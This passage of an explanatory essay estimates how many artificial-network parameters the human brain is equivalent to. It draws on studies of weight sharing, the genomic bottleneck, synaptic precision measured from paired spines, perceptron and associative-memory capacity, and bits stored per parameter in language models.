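### Circuits that repeat across the visual field

Repeated circuits could make a much larger difference. In the earlier example of a simple eye, nine shared parameters served the same function as 9,000 synapses, because all 1,000 neurons detected the same kind of edge.

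A fruit fly's eye has 700 to 900 facets, and the region behind them is a regular grid of columns that contain nearly the same circuit. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this region built from its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns, and 1,513,231 connections between neurons.

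The model has 734 free parameters. Each type of neuron has two, one for its resting voltage and one for how quickly its voltage changes. The others set the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. A connection with ten synapses is twice as strong as one with five between the same two types, wherever it is in the grid. The model has about 2,000 connections for every free parameter.

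The team trained the model on video clips to estimate motion in the scene, without recordings from real neurons. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies of flies. Some neurons in this part of the brain respond more when the light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also correctly identified the fly's well-known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the free parameters at random, the predictions about direction of motion were poor, so the 734 trained values clearly contribute to the model's accuracy.

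The figure of 734 understates the circuit's complexity because the connectome had already supplied the wiring and the number of synapses in each connection. The team says that without the connectome, they would have had to estimate well over a million parameters. A separate small network, with its own parameters, turned the model's activity into an estimate of motion.

The team also assumed, without testing this, that every column was the same. The model's success shows that shared weights are enough to reproduce the typical behaviour of each cell type, but small differences between columns wouldn't show up in that comparison. The fly's visual system is one of the most regular pieces of nervous tissue known, and most of the human cortex has no such obvious grid.

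### What genes can specify

If a few rules in the genome set most synapses, a short description might replace a long list of weights even where there is no grid. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that the genome has room for nothing else. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible kinds, so it can hold at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

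which is less than a gigabyte. To name one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 100 billion. A full list of which neuron each of 100 trillion synapses connects to would therefore take

10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome is about 600,000 times too small to list every connection in the brain, even if it described nothing else. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. *Lost in translation* makes a similar comparison with only one bit per synapse, and the genome is still about 17,000 times too small. The problem doesn't arise for small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has ample room to list every connection.

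Larger animals nevertheless do many things without learning them. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Zador concludes that genes must encode rules for building circuits, perhaps including one basic cortical circuit that the brain copies many times.

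He and three colleagues later tested whether short rules could produce a network that works before any training (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used an ordinary network with about 600,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, and gave each of its units a binary label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two units and output the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the two networks, so that the large one ended up with weights that the small one could reproduce.

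| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. The network for photographs was convolutional and already shared its weights across the image, so the 92-fold reduction is in addition to the reduction from that sharing.

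The experiment shows that a working network can have far fewer independent weights than connections. But the heavily compressed networks lost accuracy, and the tasks were simple. Networks set up this way started ahead but learned no faster afterwards, and rules learned from digits didn't help with pictures of clothing. These results fall far short of showing that a compact rule could describe a brain that has learned a language and a profession.

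The bottleneck limits how much information genes can contribute to the brain's wiring, and any other information in the wiring must come from experience or chance. This limit alone doesn't show that most synapses lack a separately learned weight. The small genome is compatible with the view that most of the brain is innate and a few rules explain most synapses, but also with the view that most of it is learned, since genes could never have set so many synapses one by one.

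An engineer also has to account for innate synapses. Zador notes that an artificial network starts without the benefit of evolution, so its training has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns. If a synapse's strength is innate but no one knows the rule behind it, a model still needs a parameter for it. Cotra saw this problem with her genome anchor. Innate synapses therefore lower the parameter count only where an engineer can find a pattern that many of them share.

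### Whether repeated synapses learn separately

Synapses that start out the same can still learn different things. The genome can give 1,000 copies of an edge detector the same initial wiring, but each copy then receives signals from its own part of the scene, and plasticity changes each synapse according to the activity that reaches it. In the simple eye, the 9,000 synapses might start as 1,000 copies of the same nine strengths and then become different. They count as separate adjustable quantities from the beginning.

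Whether a model needs separate weights for every copy of a feature detector depends on what the copies learn. If edges look much the same everywhere in a scene, the copies will learn nearly the same thing, and most of the differences between them will be noise that a convolutional network can ignore. But if the top of the scene is usually sky and the bottom is usually ground, some of the differences will be useful, and a network that shares all its weights across positions will lose them.

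Outside vision, repeated wiring is weaker evidence for weight sharing. Zador points out that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, though each has its own peculiarities. But visual cortex learns to recognise faces and auditory cortex learns to recognise voices, so one set of weights couldn't do both jobs. Copies of a circuit can share weights only if they do the same job, and beyond the early stages of the senses it is hard to find many cortical circuits that clearly do.

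Language models also apply the same weights at every position in a text. This kind of sharing gives artificial networks no advantage over the brain, because a person reading one word after another uses the same synapses each time.

### How far sharing could lower the parameter count

Weights can be shared only among synapses that have copies elsewhere, so even an enormous saving in one region may hardly change the total. If a fraction s of all synapses belong to repeated circuits, and each shared parameter replaces r of them, then

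parameters = synapses × (1 − s + s/r).

With r at 1,000, the results are:

| Share of synapses in repeated circuits | Parameter count falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 90 |

Raising r to 10,000 makes almost no difference to the first three rows. Visual areas take up roughly a fifth of the human neocortex, so the first row is a reasonable guess. The second row would require a lot of repetition outside those areas too. The parameter count would fall tenfold only if nine-tenths of the brain's synapses were copies that do the same job, and neither the fly model nor the genome's size gives much reason to expect that in people.

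Using a more accurate synapse count multiplies the implied number of parameters by about 2, though factors from 1 to 3 are plausible. Correcting for duplicate synapses divides it by 1.04 to 1.6, and correcting for repeated circuits divides it by perhaps 1.25 to 2. Together, the three corrections roughly cancel, with a combined factor between about 0.3 and 2.3. An initial estimate of 100 trillion synapses therefore implies 30 to 230 trillion parameters.

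## How precisely the strength of a synapse is set

Duplicate synapses also help to show how much information a single weight can hold, which depends on how precisely learning sets it. A synapse can use many different levels of strength if learning always sets it within a few per cent of the target, but only a few levels if the result is often off by half.

An axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same short stretch of dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and sit on the same part of the same neuron, so learning should give them the same strength. Any difference between them is a measure of the error in setting that strength. These pairs are useful because nobody can run the same history through one synapse twice to see whether it ends at the same strength.

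### Twenty-six levels from seventeen pairs

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) applied this idea to adult rats in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used tissue from CA1, an area of the hippocampus, which helps form new memories of facts. An electron microscope can't show a synapse's strength directly, so they measured the volume of each spine's head, which is closely correlated with strength.

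Their main sample was a block of 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. It contained 449 synapses, 287 of them on spines that lay completely inside the block. Ten pairs of these spines shared both an axon and a dendrite, and tissue from two more rats added seven pairs. The team left out three spines served by a single axon terminal because the middle one was larger than its neighbours, possibly as a result of competition for the terminal's supplies.

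The two heads in a pair were nearly the same size. The team measured the mismatch with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Two heads with volumes of 92 and 108, for example, have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, so their coefficient is 0.08. The median for the 17 pairs was 0.083, and pairs of small spines matched as closely as pairs of large ones. The coefficient was 0.39 for 127 pairs that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, and those spines were no more alike than spines picked at random.

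The largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range, the team placed them about two standard deviations apart. Since the error is a fixed percentage of the size, each level is larger than the one below it by a fixed ratio:

1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 ≈ 1.168

(The factor of 1.015 comes from the exact threshold they chose.) The number of levels is then

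ln 60 / ln 1.168 ≈ 4.09 / 0.156 ≈ 26,

and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

Neighbouring levels still overlap under the team's criterion, so an ideal observer would assign a spine to the right level only 69% of the time. If the levels were four standard deviations apart, mistakes would be rare and about 14 levels would fit, which is 3.8 bits. Choices like this change the number of bits fairly little, because halving the number of levels removes only one bit.

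### A second analysis of the same tissue

Some of the same researchers later replaced the evenly spaced levels with a count based on the spines actually present. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted 288 spine heads from the original block by size. They put the smallest head in a bin with every head that matched it to within a coefficient of variation of 0.12, the median for the block's ten pairs. The smallest remaining head started the next bin, and so on, which gave 24 bins covering a 163-fold range of sizes.

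If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse's size would carry log₂ 24 = 4.59 bits. They were not, so the team also calculated the Shannon entropy, which allows for unequal frequencies:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of spines in the i-th bin. This gave 4.1 bits, the same as for 17 equally common sizes.

The rise from 0.083 to 0.12 may come from a different formula for the standard deviation rather than from less closely matched synapses. Samavat and colleagues divided by one less than the number of measurements. For two measurements, this makes the result √2 times larger than dividing by two, and 0.083 × √2 is 0.117. The pair with volumes of 92 and 108 would go from 0.08 to 0.113.

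The new method is much less sensitive to extreme cases than the 2015 method. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study of CA1, with a head of 0.55 cubic micrometres, would raise the new count from 24 levels to 25, while the 2015 method would then give 39. The estimates of 4.7 and 4.1–4.6 bits come largely from the same block of tissue, about the size of a red blood cell, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The standard error on the 24 levels is more than 5.

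### A region where the partners don't match

*Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) applied the 2015 method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the rat hippocampus. The researchers studied two rats with electrodes implanted on both sides of the brain. They stimulated one side with rapid bursts of pulses that cause long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength, and used the other side as a control.

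On the control side, the median coefficient for ten pairs was 0.46 and sizes varied 73-fold, which gave 6.5 levels, or 2.7 bits. Thirty minutes after the bursts, the stimulated side had more small spines and more large ones. Sizes there varied 236-fold and the coefficient for eight pairs was 0.26, which gave 12.9 levels, or 3.7 bits.

With so few pairs, the fall from 0.46 to 0.26 wasn't statistically significant. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the same tissue in *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* (2024). They sorted spines into bins and got lower figures, 2 bits on the control side and 3 bits on the stimulated side. In two other rats, the figure was 2.7 bits two hours after stimulation.

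The control result exposes a problem with the method. Spines picked at random on that side also had a coefficient of 0.46, so sharing an axon and a dendrite had no detectable effect on how similar the spines' sizes were. Yet the formula still gave 2.7 bits, because it compares a typical mismatch with the distance between the largest and smallest spines in the sample, and in any varied population that distance is many times larger. The same problem appears in CA1, where putting the 0.39 for unrelated spines into the 2015 formula gives seven levels, or 2.8 bits.

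A stricter use of the same measurements is to ask how much closer partners are than unrelated spines. In CA1 their mismatch is nearly five times smaller, so knowing the shared history narrows down a spine's size about fivefold. Each halving of the uncertainty is worth one bit, which gives

log₂(0.39 / 0.083) ≈ 2.2 bits.

In the dentate gyrus, the same calculation gives zero bits on the control side and about 0.9 bits after potentiation. These figures are rough, and they leave out any information a synapse stored from signals its partner didn't receive. But they are closer to the amount a synapse stores than 4.7 bits, which is a capacity the brain would reach only if it used every level equally and kept neighbouring levels distinct.

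### Variety is not the same as storage

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published spine sizes from animals including mice, cats, macaques, dolphins and people. They calculated an entropy of 1.9 to 3.4 bits for spine volumes and surface areas, equivalent to 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes. For spine volume in the rat hippocampus, they got 2.7 to 2.8 bits.

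To decide how far apart two sizes must be to count as different, they used an estimate of the random variation in the number of actin molecules, which form a spine's internal skeleton, rather than pairs. Changing that estimate by half can change the entropy by as much as 40%. Their other main result was that spine volumes are about as varied as they could be for a given average size. That could mean that the brain stores as much information as possible, but a random process would also produce this variety.

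Variety alone is weak evidence, because a feature can vary a lot from spine to spine without reflecting much of a synapse's past activity. Spine length had the highest entropy of any feature they examined, 4 to 5 bits. Yet Bartol and colleagues had found that paired spines in CA1 matched closely in head volume but not in the length of their necks, the thin stalks that account for much of a spine's length.

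### Two states in the visual cortex

The hippocampus contains only a small share of the brain's synapses, so an average for the whole brain depends mostly on the cortex. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) mapped the connections between 334 pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in the upper layers of one mouse's primary visual cortex. These cells formed 1,960 synapses with one another. In 160 cases, one cell connected to another through exactly two synapses.

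The team found that the spine sizes fit two overlapping groups better than one continuous spread. About 77% of the synapses belonged to a group centred on a head volume of 0.04 cubic micrometres, and 23% to a group centred on 0.17, more than four times as large. Within each group, sizes typically varied by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

Partners usually belonged to the same group. Both were small in 49% of the pairs, both were large in 33%, and the other 18% had one of each. The correlation between their groups was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. But when the team removed the effect of the group, the partners' sizes were no longer correlated. A spine that was large for its group was no more likely than any other to have a partner that was large for its group.

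On this evidence, only the choice between small and large reflects the activity that two synapses share, and the rest of the variation looks like noise. The entropy of a 23/77 split is

0.23 × log₂(1/0.23) + 0.77 × log₂(1/0.77) ≈ 0.49 + 0.29 = 0.78 bits.

Even this is an upper limit on how much information the two states store, because paired synapses aren't always in the same state. If each synapse independently had a 10% chance of being in the wrong state, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the pairs would be mixed, the same share as in the mouse. Each synapse would then store about half a bit about the history it shares with its partner.

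The evidence for two separate states is limited. A distribution with two peaks fitted the paired synapses better than one with a single peak, but only with p = 0.04. The two peaks also disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included synapses from other axons onto the same neurons. They think this is because those axons came from a mixture of cell types, each with its own range of synapse sizes.

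They also aren't certain what the two groups are. Each synapse may be a switch with two stable states, or learning may drive continuously adjustable synapses to pile up at an upper and a lower limit. They consider a switch somewhat more likely, because it is hard to see how the alternative would produce such a strong match in state but none in the remaining variation.

### Why the results differ

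The published figures differ partly because they are estimates of different quantities. The table lists them beside the stricter estimate of how much synapses record about a shared history.

| Study | Tissue | Pairs | Published bits per synapse | Bits about the shared history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat CA1 | 17 | 4.7 | about 2.2 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Rat CA1, same block | 10 | 4.1–4.6 | not calculated |
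| Bromer and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus, control | 10 | 2.7 | about 0 |
| Bromer and colleagues | Rat dentate gyrus, potentiated | 8 | 3.7 | about 0.9 |
| Karbowski and Urban | Several mammals | none | 1.9–3.4 | can't be calculated |
| Dorkenwald and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex | 160 | 0.78 (from the 23/77 split) | about 0.5 |

The distance between synapses might explain the gap that remains even in the last column. The two synapses in each CA1 pair were within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, while those in the cortical pairs were often on different branches, with a median separation of 46.5 micrometres. Signals confined to one stretch of dendrite could set neighbouring synapses to the same precise size but leave distant ones different. In their paper on potentiation, Samavat and colleagues point out this difference and argue that cortical pairs probably hold more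 than one bit.

Dorkenwald and colleagues tested whether distance matters by splitting their synapse pairs at the median distance. The correlation between states was 0.75 for the more distant half and 0.53 for the closer half, so distance doesn't seem to weaken the match in state. But the closer half included synapses more than 40 micrometres apart, so the test can't rule out a precise match in size between immediate neighbours.

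The dentate gyrus is better evidence that closeness isn't enough to make synapses match. Its pairs also shared a dendrite and an axon, but they didn't match on the control side. Bromer and colleagues suggest that this is because its neurons fire rarely and their spikes spread poorly back into the dendrites, where they would signal to a synapse that the neuron had fired. Samavat and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Motta and others of pairs on the same dendrite in the somatosensory cortex. Those pairs fell into a large group and a small group, with coefficients of variation below 0.5, a much looser limit than the 0.083 found in CA1. The type of neuron probably matters more than distance.

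Seventeen pairs are enough to show that partners in CA1 match, since the team put the odds of so close a match among random spines at one in 5,000, but too few to determine the average error precisely. The cortical study had almost ten times as many pairs, but they all came from one mouse and one cell type. Measurement error could obscure a match as close as 8%, but it would have to be very large to completely obscure a shared component in sizes that vary by a factor of 1.7.

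CA1 synapses therefore look unusually precise. One or two bits is a more reasonable guess than 4.7 for an average synapse in the brain, though nobody has measured enough regions to be confident.

### How long a strength lasts

A precisely set strength is useful for long-term memory only if it stays at the value learning set. Spines change size spontaneously. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite experiments in which large fluctuations continued even when drugs blocked neural activity, and they suspect that these fluctuations cause much of the variation within their two groups. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years.

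If two partners fluctuate independently, they become less alike and retain less information about their shared history. If fluctuations raised the mismatch in CA1 fourfold, from 0.083 to 0.33, the stored information would fall from 2.2 bits to about 0.2 by the stricter calculation. Two states separated by a large gap would remain distinguishable after much more drift than neighbouring levels 17% apart, so large differences are better suited to lasting storage.

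The CA1 pairs are some evidence against heavy drift. The researchers didn't choose them just after the animal had learned something, so the mismatch of 0.083 includes whatever fluctuation had built up. Either these synapses drift very little, or continuing activity keeps reducing the size differences within each pair. In the second case, their sizes could precisely reflect recent activity but retain little information from a month earlier. A single electron microscope image can't show which explanation is right.

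Random activity also wears memories away. *Stochastic synaptic dynamics under learning*, a 2025 modelling study, simulates synapses that respond to randomly timed spikes. It measures capacity as the number of later training sessions a memory survives before half of the neurons it activates are the wrong ones. Approximations that replaced the random spikes with average firing rates substantially overestimated this capacity.

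Karbowski and Urban think that long-term memory may be stored in the pattern across many synapses, so that losing any one of them hardly matters. They found that the distribution of spine lengths in the human hippocampus is similar from the age of 2 to 71, although individual spines come and go. This doesn't show that any particular memory has survived, because the distribution could stay the same even if every synapse changed. But storing one memory across many synapses would make it last longer, though it would take several unreliable strengths to hold what one reliable strength could.

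### How long it takes to read a strength

Even a stable, precise strength is hard to detect from a synapse's behaviour, because many spikes release no neurotransmitter. If each spike has a probability p of causing a release, the number of releases after n spikes has a relative error of

√((1 − p) / (n × p)).

Bartol and colleagues asked how many spikes would bring this error down to 0.083:

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

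| Probability of release | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 22 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 10 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |

The paper uses the calculation to estimate how long a synapse must average its own activity to set its size so precisely. These times are minimums, because the calculation leaves out every other source of noise. The paper notes that chemical reactions inside spines do add up calcium signals over minutes to hours. Reading the synapse's strength from its neurotransmitter releases would take as many spikes as setting it, so no single spike can reveal which of 26 levels the synapse is at.

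People recognise a face in much less than a minute, so the brain can't be reading each strength this way. It doesn't have to, because a neuron adds up signals from many synapses. At a release probability of 0.2, the response of one synapse to one spike has a relative error of 200%. If 1,000 equally strong synapses each receive one spike and release independently, the error in their total is 200% / √1,000, or about 6%. Small errors in the strengths themselves also partly cancel in the sum. Noisy neurotransmitter release is therefore no reason to leave a synapse out of the parameter count, but it does make fine distinctions between individual strengths less useful.

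### Where the "petabyte" came from

A much larger claim than 4.7 bits per synapse reached the public. The Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), a press release about the CA1 study, quotes its co-author Terrence Sejnowski as putting the brain's capacity at "at least a petabyte", or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. At 100 trillion synapses, the study's own figure gives

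10¹⁴ × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 59 terabytes,

which is about a seventeenth of a petabyte. The better central estimate of 200 trillion synapses gives about 120 terabytes, and even a quadrillion gives only 0.59 petabytes. To reach a full petabyte, the brain would need 1.7 quadrillion synapses, all as precise as those in CA1.

The "10 times" in the title doesn't follow from the bits either. According to the release, earlier estimates were one to two bits per synapse, so 4.7 bits is 2.4 to 4.7 times as many. Thomas Bartol says in the release that there are ten times more distinct *sizes* than people had thought, but ten times as many sizes add only 3.3 bits. The release also describes paired synapses as differing by about 8%. That is their coefficient of variation, and two spines with that coefficient actually differ by 12% or 17%, depending on which version of the standard deviation the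 team used.

The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) repeated the tenfold claim for the second analysis, although that analysis had slightly lowered the estimate. It also assigned 4.1 to 4.6 bits to each of the 24 size categories, but that figure applies to each synapse. The plain-language summary published with *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* was more careful, saying that earlier work may have underestimated the brain's capacity by an order of magnitude and that confirming this would take more measurements, including in other brain regions.

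The figure from CA1 is still in use. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) repeats an upper bound based on 10¹⁴ synapses at about 5 bits each. But the number of levels a weight can take is a poor guide to how much a network can recall. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) also cites about 5 bits for a biological synapse, yet the simulated memory networks it tested stored at most 0.64 bits per trainable weight.

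### From bits to parameters

Limited precision doesn't change the number of adjustable quantities. A synapse with two possible strengths still has one strength that learning can set, just as a synapse with 26 does. In the counting sense, each synapse is still one parameter, so 100 trillion synapses count as 100 trillion parameters.

In terms of storage, how many parameters a synapse is worth depends on how many bits each parameter holds. If a parameter holds 4 bits, a synapse that stores 4.7 bits is worth about 1.2 parameters and one that stores half a bit is worth about 0.12, which puts the whole brain between 12 and 120 trillion parameters. The most reasonable guess for the brain as a whole is one or two bits per synapse, which makes each synapse worth 0.25 to 0.5 parameters and the brain worth 25 to 50 trillion.

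## How many bits each weight of a network can store

The estimate of 25 to 50 trillion parameters assumed that each parameter holds 4 bits, the computer memory a compact weight takes up. A network usually stores less information than that in each weight, because weights matter only through their effect on the network's outputs, and many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

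### Two weights and four patterns

The perceptron, a model of a single neuron that Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1958, is small enough to check by hand. It outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and no if it is below. Storing a pattern means finding weights that produce the right output for a given input. If the right outputs are random, each stored pattern stores one bit.

Suppose a perceptron has two weights and has to answer these four inputs:

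| Input | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | w₁ |
| (0, 1) | w₂ |
| (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ |
| (1, −1) | w₁ − w₂ |

There are 2⁴ = 16 possible lists of answers, but the perceptron can give only eight of them. For example, if w₁ and w₂ are both positive, so is their sum, so no weights can give yes, yes and no for the first three inputs. The answers depend only on the sign of each weight and on which weight is larger in absolute value. Weights of 2 and 1 give yes for all four inputs, and so do weights of 2.3 and 1.1.

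If each weight had 26 levels, the pair would have 676 possible settings, which take 9.4 bits to write down. But the pair can produce only eight lists of answers, so it can store only log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or 1.5 bits per weight. Four levels (−2, −1, 1 and 2) are enough to produce all eight lists, so the other 22 don't increase how much the pair can store.

Thomas Cover worked out the general case in 1965. With n weights and m inputs that aren't specially aligned, the number of lists of answers a perceptron can give is

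C(m, n) = 2 × [(m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose n−1)].

A perceptron with two weights can produce 2m of the 2^m possible lists of yes-or-no outputs for m inputs. That is all 4 lists for two inputs, 6 of 8 for three, 8 of 16 for four and 10 of 32 for five. With any number of weights, a perceptron can produce exactly half of the lists when there are twice as many inputs as weights. If it has thousands of weights, it can almost certainly fit a set of random patterns slightly smaller than twice the number of weights, but almost certainly not a set slightly larger. A perceptron whose weights can take any value therefore stores about 2 bits per weight, however precise the weights are.

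### What coarser weights cost

If each weight can only be −1 or +1, n weights have 2ⁿ settings and can store at most n bits. In 1989, Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated that the true limit is about 0.833 bits per weight. They used a method from statistical physics that didn't amount to a proof, and mathematicians took more than three decades to find one. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) lowered the upper bound to 0.847. According to Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, Ding and Sun proved that at least 0.833 is possible, and Huang completed the proof in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024). A weight with unlimited precision can therefore store about 2.4 times as many bits as a weight with two levels.

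Real synapses have a further restriction, because an excitatory synapse can't become inhibitory. Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2016), in *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision*, calculated the capacity of a perceptron whose weights take the values 0, 1, 2 and so on up to L. For weights with more than a few levels, their results fit

bits per weight ≈ 1 − 0.5 / L^0.85.

The table gives their values for two levels and for unlimited levels, and uses the fit for the rest.

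| Levels | Bits needed to specify the level | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 |

A synapse with the 26 levels that Bartol and colleagues found in CA1 would store about a fifth of its 4.7 bits in this task. A synapse with eight levels would store nearly as much. This is also a physics calculation, and it assumes random patterns and a single neuron, but it is strong evidence that synapses store less than their number of levels implies.

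These limits also assume that learning finds the best possible weights, which is hard when the weights are coarse. Gong and Li proved that for two-valued weights nearly all solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching any other solution requires changing a substantial fraction of the weights. A method that improves a few weights at a time will rarely find an isolated solution. Baldassi and colleagues found that rare clusters of neighbouring solutions also exist, and that learning methods can reach them. In every case they tested, these clusters existed up to at least 90% of capacity.

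### Willshaw and Hopfield memories

A perceptron gives one yes-or-no answer, whereas a memory usually has to recall a whole pattern. The Willshaw memory does this with synapses that are either off or on. It stores pairs of patterns, such as a face, which activates a few input units, and a name, which activates a few output units. Every synapse is off at first. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* describes how the network stores a pair by switching on every synapse from an active input to an active output. To recall the name, the network activates the inputs for the face, and an output fires if its synapses from all of those inputs are on.

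With n inputs, n outputs and k active units in each pattern, the capacity follows in three steps:

1. The network works best when about half its synapses are on. An output that should stay silent then fires by mistake with a probability of (1/2)ᵏ. With n outputs, that makes about one mistake per recall if k = log₂ n.
2. Each pair switches on k² of the n² synapses, some of which are already on. Half are still off after m pairs if (1 − k²/n²)ᵐ = 1/2, which gives m ≈ (n²/k²) × ln 2.
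3. Specifying which k of the n outputs belong to a pattern takes about k × log₂ n bits, which is k².

The total is m × k² = n² × ln 2, or about 0.69 bits for each of the n² synapses. Only very large networks come close to this. *A Massively Parallel Associative Memory Based on Sparse Neural Networks* (2013) gives 0.68 bits per synapse, and half that when the network has to complete a pattern from part of it. At the maximum, half the synapses are on, so the state of each has an entropy of one bit, but only 0.69 bits can be recovered. If the network keeps storing pairs, nearly every synapse ends up on and the network loses all the pairs.

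A Hopfield network connects every pair of units and recovers a stored pattern from a damaged version. For each memory, its learning rule adds 1 to a connection if the two units agree and subtracts 1 if they differ. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) gives a limit of about 0.14 memories per unit, even with precise synapses. A network of 100 units could then store about 14 memories of 100 bits each, or 1,400 bits. It has 4,950 connections, so it stores an average of about 0.28 bits per connection. The usual figure of 0.14 bits counts two synapses for each pair, one in each direction. After 14 memories, each connection has one of 15 possible values, which would take almost 4 bits to specify.

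Most of the shortfall comes from the learning rule. Each unit is a perceptron, so better-chosen weights could in principle store up to 2 bits each, about 14 times as much as the rule achieves. Weights with unlimited precision can store only 2.4 times as much as weights with two levels. The brain's learning rule may therefore affect its storage more than the precision of its synapses does.

### Facts in language models

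Language models have many layers and learn by backpropagation, so the capacities of single neurons and simple memories don't automatically apply to them. Researchers have to measure how much these models store. This is hard to do with ordinary text, because a model can predict a sentence by memorising it or by using general patterns of the language. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the model on invented facts with a known number of bits, or on random text, which has no such patterns.

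Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote short biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million invented people and trained models on them from scratch. Each person had a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The details other than the name came to 47.6 bits per person. The models followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with small changes, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The researchers measured what a model had stored by how much probability it gave to the correct names and details.

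When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The facts about ten million people, including their names, amount to about 520 million bits, so storing them takes about 260 million parameters at 2 bits each. The 2-bit figure held for shallow and deep models, for different kinds of invented facts, and for other common model designs. The models could answer questions about the people after a little further training, so they had not just memorized sentences.

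Models stored only about 1 bit per parameter, instead of 2, when each fact appeared just 100 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storage of these facts fell 20-fold when the training data contained seven parts useless text to one part biographies. Adding a marker to the start of each biography, to distinguish it from the useless text, reduced the loss to twofold. Much of the internet is closer to the useless text than to the biographies, so a model trained on ordinary web pages may store much less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

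A test on full-sized models supports the link between a model's parameter count and the number of facts it stores, although it doesn't measure bits. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on increasingly obscure facts. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of the parameter count. In a set of 100 models with known release dates, newer models answered no more of these questions correctly than older ones of the same size. This suggests that better training methods haven't greatly raised the number of facts a parameter can hold. The relationship is loose, so an estimate of a model's size from its answers can easily be off by a factor of three.

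### Random text and random labels

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation using random text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team drew each token at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. A model that has memorised a sequence can predict its tokens, and a program can use those predictions to compress the sequence. If the compressed version takes 200 bits, the model must hold the other 504.

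The team trained small models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of sequences. The total memorised rose with the size of the set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average memorised per parameter by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The true limits could be higher, since training may not find the best weights.

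*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same method to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays unchanged. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per added weight. The model stored 3.95 bits per weight when all of its own weights were trained instead.

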